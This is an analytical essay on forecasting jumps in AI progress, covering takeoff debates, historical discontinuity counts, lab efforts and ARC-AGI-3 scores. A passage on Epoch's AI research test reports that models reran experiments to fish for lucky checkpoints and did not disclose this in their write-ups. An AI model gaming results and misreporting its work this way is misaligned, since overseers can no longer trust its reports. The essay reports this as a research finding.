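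His objection to measuring Go in handicap stones was part of a wider distrust of smooth curves found in hindsight. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year its IQ goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate is the same in both years, but people identify the right thing to measure only later.

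Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano had said in advance that AlphaGo's victory would be on trend. Christiano could not immediately point to such a prediction, although Yamashita's 2011 forecast came close. The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave about a 30% chance that a program would beat a top Go player in 2016. Most people had not yet heard of AlphaGo at the time, though DeepMind's chief executive had already hinted at a breakthrough.

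Christiano's best reply was that if extending trends is such a poor method, Yudkowsky should be able to predict some trends that will break. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything measurable, including test scores, robotics, translation and the size of the AI industry. Yudkowsky said that he could not have picked out Go in 2015, and that he would have had to bet on a collection of trends, expecting a few to break upwards. That position is reasonable but hard to test without agreeing on the collection and on how many breaks would count in his favour.

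A new case came up two months later with EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play each. By one outside estimate, an earlier DeepMind program would have needed four times as much play. Yudkowsky thought this might refute Christiano's view, because DeepMind had put a lot of work into Atari. Christiano answered that DeepMind had not been trying to learn from so little play, that a small academic group had held the previous record, and that records had already been improving by a factor of two to four each year. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had seriously attempted the same task and failed.

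This is a good answer if he was right about how hard people had tried. But it shows that his rule depends heavily on information outsiders rarely have, and on how narrowly one defines the task.

### The boundary of a field

A reader of the exchange turned this into a general objection that, after any jump, a defender of Christiano's rule can define the field so narrowly that hardly anyone seems to have been working in it. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships are included. If AlphaZero had put chess ten years ahead of its trend, someone could have said, correctly, that hardly anybody had combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search.

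Christiano replied that one should start from a task people care about and ask how much of the progress on it came from sudden, unexpected advances. He thinks only a small share did. A new method is usually worse than the old one at first, and in an important field people notice it and invest in it well before it catches up. An observer can then track the performance of both methods and estimate when the new one will overtake the old.

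Learned weather models only partly fit this description. They started out worse than physics models, as he would expect, but overtook them so quickly that someone tracking the performance of both would have had very few data points from which to predict that this would happen.

Protein structure is a harder case for Christiano, because AlphaFold 2 made a large jump in a field with many researchers. He said in 2021 that he did not know how large the field was, and guessed that the result had little economic value. He could call the problem neglected because drug companies had spent almost nothing on it. But many biologists considered it one of the most important problems in their subject, so someone applying his rule in 2017 might well have classed it as crowded.

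The rule would be much easier to test if forecasters fixed the boundary in advance. They could name a task, estimate yearly spending on it, and say how large a jump would surprise them at that level of spending. Neither man did this for a list of fields.

### What the two views predict for a neglected domain

Suppose a few academics have made slow progress on a problem for years, and a large lab then assigns a team to it. On Christiano's view, a jump worth several years of progress would not be surprising. The jump should be larger if less had been spent on the problem before, and progress should become steadier as other companies follow.

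Yudkowsky also allows for a jump, but is less specific about it. It might come from the lab, from a small group with an unusual idea, or not at all. He would expect some trends to break without knowing which, and would take little comfort from a particular trend having been smooth so far.

Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore mostly agree about neglected domains. They disagree mainly about crowded and valuable ones, where Christiano thinks large jumps become rare and Yudkowsky thinks they remain possible. Go is a poor test of the dispute because both views are consistent with what happened there. Chess is a somewhat better test, and AlphaZero's small lead over a well-developed field favours Christiano's view.

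The disagreement is also only partial. Both said they would simply extend the trend for most short-term questions, and Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

People who expect continuous progress can still think AI is dangerous. Christiano said in 2021 that his worries about AI had almost nothing to do with the speed of takeoff. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him telling a Toronto audience in November 2026 that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

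### AI Impacts' counts

Each man could pick examples that supported his view, so a count is more useful than more examples. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It found that 20 of the trends contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 contained a jump of at least a century. Ten events produced jumps of at least a century that were also clearly off the earlier trend.

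These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. They describe the result as a loose upper bound. But they studied some trends over fairly short periods and may have missed earlier or later jumps.

The chance of a jump in any given year was small. An average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year:

0.001 × 10 years = 0.01, or about 1% per decade

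This figure covers only jumps of a century or more, and none of the AI systems in the earlier cases came close to that. AI Impacts also counted 49 jumps of 10 to 100 years but judged only six of them robust, compared with 14 of the 39 larger jumps. Moderate jumps are harder to distinguish from ordinary scatter in the data, so the true number could be anywhere from six to 49. The jump in Go, at about ten years, is in this less certain range.

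The kind of measure also made a difference.

| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product | Ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| One technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | Cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | Deaths from syphilis | 8 | 1 | 1 |

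Jumps were most common in features that are useful but are not the main purpose of the work. For example, a shipbuilder can make one enormous ship without making sea transport much better. Ratings for Go programs and accuracy scores for protein structures belong in the third row, where only two of six trends had a jump and neither was large. This fits Christiano's claim that progress is smoother on the things people are trying hardest to improve, but six trends are too few to establish it.

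In its essay on human-level AI, AI Impacts concludes that a single jump, among many areas of AI research, would not raise these expectations very much and would give no reason to expect a jump in any other particular area. It adds that a substantial jump would count for more if people had already been working to improve the measure in question. Go met that condition by 2017, so it should raise a forecaster's estimate for AI in general somewhat, without showing which field is next.

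### AlexNet and the two-year baseline

AlexNet is the most famous advance in modern AI that AI Impacts did not count as a jump. It was a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, it mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every other team that year mislabelled at least 25%. The result persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks, which had been neglected until then even though the field had plenty of people.

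AI Impacts compared AlexNet with the competition's two earlier years and found no jump of more than ten years. It got the same answer whether it used the error rate itself, its logarithm or its inverse. The winning error rates in 2010 and 2011 were 28.2% and 25.8%, so the earlier rate of progress was 2.4 points a year:

(25.8 − 16.4) ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 2.9 years ahead of trend

The whole estimate of earlier progress comes from the difference between two winners. If the error rate had fallen by 0.8 points between 2010 and 2011 instead of 2.4, and the 2011 winner had still scored 25.8%, the same calculation would give

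(25.8 − 16.4) ÷ 0.8 − 1 ≈ 10.8 years

That would have been a moderate jump. The competition was also new, and teams may improve quickly in the first year or two while they learn how a test works. If so, the baseline was too steep and made AlexNet's lead look smaller. A longer record from similar image tests would be a better guide. AI Impacts' finding that AlexNet was not a ten-year jump is correct for the data it used, but it is weak evidence that progress in image recognition was smooth.

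### The efforts people forget

A forecaster would most like to know how often a large lab's entry leads to a jump, but AI Impacts' yearly rates do not show this. Measuring it would require a list of such entries, including the unsuccessful ones, and no such list exists. People remember AlphaGo because it won. A lab that works on a problem for two years without beating the existing methods may publish little, and nobody later cites it as a precedent. Facebook's StarCraft team and Tencent's protein team are known mainly because they entered public contests that ranked everyone. Two other large efforts received wide publicity before they ended.

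IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by beating two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM then turned to medicine. With Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, it developed Watson for Oncology, which used a patient's details to rank possible treatments. The hospital's doctors trained the system largely on invented cases and their own preferred treatments, so it had little chance to learn from real patients' outcomes. In 2018 the health news site STAT described internal IBM documents that criticised "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations.

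Most published studies of Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with a hospital's own doctors, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that it recommended better treatments than they did. IBM spent billions of dollars on companies that held health data, but sold much of that business in 2022.

OpenAI's robotics team came closer to success. It trained a neural network in simulation to control a robot hand, varying details such as object size and friction so that the network would cope with a real hand. In 2019 the hand solved a Rubik's Cube. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the network moved the fingers. The hand succeeded in 60% of attempts when the cube needed 15 turns, but in only 20% when it needed the maximum of 26.

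This impressive demonstration might count as a jump in one-handed manipulation alone. But it did not lead to robots that could do a wide range of useful work, and OpenAI closed the team. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, said in 2021 that a shortage of data had held the work back.

Adding such cases changes the estimate considerably. The table counts a gain of roughly eight years or more as a success. It omits StarCraft II because nobody can say how early AlphaStar came.

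| Large-lab efforts included | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind on Go, chess, proteins and weather | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Also Facebook on Brood War and Tencent on proteins | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Also Watson for Oncology and OpenAI's robotics | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Also five failures that left no public record | 3 of 13 | 23% |

The last row is hypothetical: it assumes one forgotten failure for each of the five known efforts that fell short, and the real number could be much higher. Counting AlphaStar as a success would raise the third row to 4 of 9, or 44%. Crediting DeepMind with the weather result is generous, since several groups shared in that advance. Watson for Oncology and OpenAI's robot hand had no long public record like the one for Go, so calling them failures is partly a matter of judgment.

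These percentages are rough because there are so few cases, but even the lowest is far above AI Impacts' 1% per decade. The figures are compatible because AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to a century or more of progress, and included all the years in which nobody made a special effort. The table counts much smaller gains, and only on problems that a large organisation had already decided were worth a team.

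## Whether today's neglected domains meet the same conditions

The teams behind the earlier advances mostly chose problems that suited the methods of their time. Before applying their record to a domain where AI is weak and few people have tried to improve it, a forecaster can ask six questions.

| Question | A case where the answer was yes | A case where it was no |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an agreed measure of success? | Protein structure, with CASP's accuracy scores | Cancer treatment, where most studies of Watson only compared it with a hospital's own doctors |
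| Is success cheap to check? | Go, where a program can count the final score | The process by which a protein folds, which laboratories can hardly observe |
| Is there data or a simulator? | Poker, which a computer can deal and score exactly | RNA, with few measured structures |
| Has a transferable method just appeared? | Go in late 2014, after networks had learned to predict experts' moves | Protein structure during most of its flat decade |
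| Would more computing power help? | StarCraft II, where AlphaStar trained for 44 days on 384 TPUs | Go from about 2000 to 2006, when faster computers added little |
| Will a large lab enter? | Go, after DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on it | Protein structure before 2018, when even drug companies spent almost nothing on it |

A domain can advance without meeting every condition. University groups beat poker professionals without a large lab, and Keisler's weather model needed little computing power. But every advance had an agreed measure, an easy way to check results, and either data or a simulator. Part of this pattern is inevitable, because nobody can show a large improvement in a domain that has no measure. There must also be room to improve on the current best score, which may not have been true of chess.

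The hardest condition to judge in advance is whether a useful method has just appeared. A forecaster who read about the statistics behind co-evolution in 1999 could easily have expected progress on protein structure a decade too soon.

### Gains without a dedicated team

AlphaGo and AlphaFold each worked in only one domain, so each domain needed its own team. The largest developers now put most of their effort into general models, which learn from text and many kinds of task. One model may write programs, solve mathematical problems and operate a computer, so its training can help in a domain that nobody at the company has thought about.

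Something like this happened in 2025 with ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule connecting a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC Prize, which runs the test, held a competition for purpose-built programs. The winner solved 24% of the puzzles at $0.20 each, while Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 each. A company could therefore lead without entering the competition, but the entrants worked under tight limits on computing power, so the comparison does not show that general models were the better approach for the money.

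"Neglected" may therefore mean only that developers have not trained their models for a domain. This kind of neglect can end quickly. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes a simple way to end it. A model invents problems in the domain and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this can produce millions of examples. Like self-play, this method replaces scarce human data, but it works only if the checking program is reliable.

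According to the foundation, current models can automate a domain only if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether their answers are right. Collecting the knowledge and building the checkers that provide this feedback cost money, so the foundation expects companies to start with domains where they can earn it back.

A lab may still never take up a particular domain. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, an essay from 2025, argues that the industry is too small to have many priorities, and that coding agents were almost the only competent agents it had produced that year because the leading labs mainly wanted to automate their own research. Labs have since taken on more domains. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertised a general model for tax forms, circuit boards and apartment hunting as well as programming.

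### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100%

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it needs compared with a typical successful human:

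level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only 1/15 of the total.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, and the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. These scores look like complete failure, but the formula hides early progress. Suppose a model finishes the first level of every game with 3.65 times as many actions as a person, then gets stuck:

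(1 ÷ 3.65)² × 1/15 ≈ 0.5%

A model that finishes every level with three times as many actions as a human scores 11%. If it halves its actions, its score rises to 44%, so steady improvement can look sudden on this scale.

Scores rose quickly in the summer, but they also depended heavily on how much information was kept between turns. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. An adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories, using features the developer built for its own models. The table gives the results for OpenAI's models.

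| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize measured the other scores, and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

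The score rose by 92.1 points between GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard setup and GPT-6 Astra in the adapted one. The new model accounts for 61.6 of those points if we change the setup first and 54.9 if we change the model first, or between 60% and 67% of the gain. The adapted setup accounts for the remaining 30.5 or 37.2 points.

The rest did not come from spending more on each game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best adapted run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard one. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it won.

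### Targeted training or general progress

The adapted setup gave the model no advice about the games. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that such settings are fair if a company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and makes them available to every programmer who uses its models. It is harder to say how the new model itself improved so much.

Several facts suggest general progress. OpenAI credits years of work on training and alignment, and reports large gains in mathematics, cybersecurity and computer use in the same release. The official score comes from private games that the foundation designed to differ from the public ones.

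The foundation also tested how well targeted preparation carries over to other games. It hired researchers to build setups around three public games, then tried these setups on games the researchers had not seen. With one setup, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. Hand-written setups like these would have done little to raise GPT-6 Astra's score on the private games.

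Training on thousands of invented games might have helped much more. The foundation believes that developers' models had already learned from many puzzles resembling its two earlier tests, whether or not the developers intended this. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code for the puzzles' colours without being told it. ARC-AGI-3 would be easy to imitate because its games run fast on a computer and have an exact winning condition.

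Rivals' results fit both explanations. ARC Prize's *Results* show Google and Anthropic models scoring above 97% within ten weeks of GPT-6 Astra. The companies may have made similar general advances, or all of them may have trained for a famous test. Some smaller models improved much less. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, either because it was too small or because its developer had not trained it on games.

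General progress probably explains more of the gain than training for ARC-AGI-3 does, given how many other abilities improved at the same time. But the two explanations overlap, because training on a wide variety of games may also improve a model's general ability. If the gain was general, the same models should also have improved in an obscure domain of similar difficulty, whereas they might still score around 1% there if the gain came from training for ARC-AGI-3.

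### A new test and an old plateau

A low score on a new test is weak evidence that progress is hard. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the foundation's puzzles as easy for people and hard for AI, so first scores are low by design. In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 was still too new for researchers to have tried for years and failed.

AI Impacts' formula makes the difference clear. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, four months after the launch, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.95% about 1.3 months later:

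(30.16 − 0.50) ÷ 4 ≈ 7.4 points a month

(99.95 − 30.16) ÷ 7.4 − 1.3 ≈ 8 months ahead of trend

A 70-point increase therefore works out to less than a year. This estimate is imprecise because it mixes setups and relies on a very short trend, but it shows why this rise isn't directly comparable to the decade-long jump in Go.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the puzzles, plateaued, staying below 20% for five years, until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). People were trying during that time. In 2020, 913 teams entered the first competition, and the winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations, which remained the dominant approach for the next three years.

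In 2024, programs that trained themselves on each new puzzle's examples reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI's reasoning models soon did well too. The total prize money had also grown from $20,000 to more than $1 million, so a new method and more attention came at the same time, as in several of the earlier cases. Because ARC-AGI-1 had resisted many attempts before 2024, its plateau was a far stronger reason to expect slow progress than ARC-AGI-3's first scores were.

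### Work that is expensive to check

Like Go, ARC-AGI-3 has an agreed score, an exact winning condition and a fast simulator. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much real work. Results have been worse on problems where answers take longer to check.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Epoch asked two general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train a language model, and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours. It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

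Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. It achieved 15% of the gain at equal training time and without counting score increases from rerunning the same experiment.

Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments and benefited from lucky results. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Training results vary by chance, and if they typically vary by 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the true value. Neither model's write-up made this clear, so the researchers had to check the results themselves.

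This task had a measure of success and plenty of data, and AI companies were interested, but getting feedback took a lot of compute. If, for illustration, one training run takes 30 GPU-hours, then 3,000 GPU-hours allow only 100 runs, and random variation will make their results harder to interpret. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, learned from 4.9 million games, each with a definite winner.

Expensive feedback is only part of the explanation. Newer models that were probably trained on the SDPO paper still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially reconstructing SDPO, while Claude Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to rebuild the method. The models had trouble both finding a new idea and implementing a known one. The comparison covers only one human invention, and Owen and Bye add that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

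In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches the same conclusion from two case studies, and argues that the usual tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks. Mowshowitz noticed a similar contrast in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what its user wanted.

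This evidence supports a gap, but it is weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because open-ended work has no agreed scale. The gap in scores could also widen while the delay stays constant. Suppose performance on verifiable tasks doubles every year and open-ended work follows exactly two years behind. When verifiable tasks reach 40 points, open-ended work is at 10. A year later the scores are 80 and 20, so the gap has grown from 30 points to 60, though the delay is still two years. Someone who expects open-ended work to stay far behind needs evidence that the delay is getting longer.

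### A forecast with invented numbers

Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that a neglected domain will make a jump worth at least eight years of earlier progress within the next five years. It is the product of three chances:

chance of a jump = chance of entry × chance that the conditions hold, given entry × chance of a jump, given both

All the numbers that follow are invented. Take 100 neglected domains, of which 20 have a measure, cheap checking, data or a simulator, and a method that can use them. Large labs enter nine of these 20 and six of the other 80. The chance of entry is then 15 in 100, and the conditions hold in nine of the 15 domains that labs enter, or 60%. If 60% of those nine efforts bring a jump, and efforts on the unsuitable domains never do, the result is

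0.15 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 5.4%

Labs prefer problems that look ready, so the middle figure is 60% even though only 20% of the domains are suitable. Using 20% would give 1.8%, a third of the right answer.

The last two chances multiply to 36%, close to the 38% of known large-lab efforts that succeeded by the earlier count. That count included efforts on unsuitable problems, so replacing the last factor alone with 38% would double-count the chance that the conditions fail.

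We can see which factor matters most by varying one at a time over a range that a forecaster might reasonably consider.

| Factor | Range | Chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 2% to 60% | 0.7% to 21.6% |
| Conditions hold, given entry | 30% to 90% | 2.7% to 8.1% |
| Jump, given both | 30% to 80% | 2.7% to 7.2% |

Whether a lab enters a domain has the largest effect because it is the most uncertain factor. A domain close to a company's products might have a better than even chance of getting a team, while an obscure one might have almost no chance. The precedents are also least informative about this factor, because they are all problems that somebody took up. Nobody has published a list of the problems that DeepMind considered and rejected. AlQuraishi's description of what attracts the company helps a little, but he based it on the same successful choices.

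Large labs are already certain to work on AI research, so the forecast depends on the other two factors. Epoch's test suggests that resource-intensive checking and poor execution were still limiting models in 2026.

The formula leaves out jumps that come from general models. In the invented example, 11 suitable domains never get a dedicated team. If general progress brings a jump in half of them, that adds 5.5 jumps per 100 domains and raises the total from 5.4% to 10.9%. The cases from 2015 to 2020 can't be used to estimate that share, because their systems were all purpose-built. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is more relevant, but how well it supports a share as high as half depends on how much of the rise came without training for the test.
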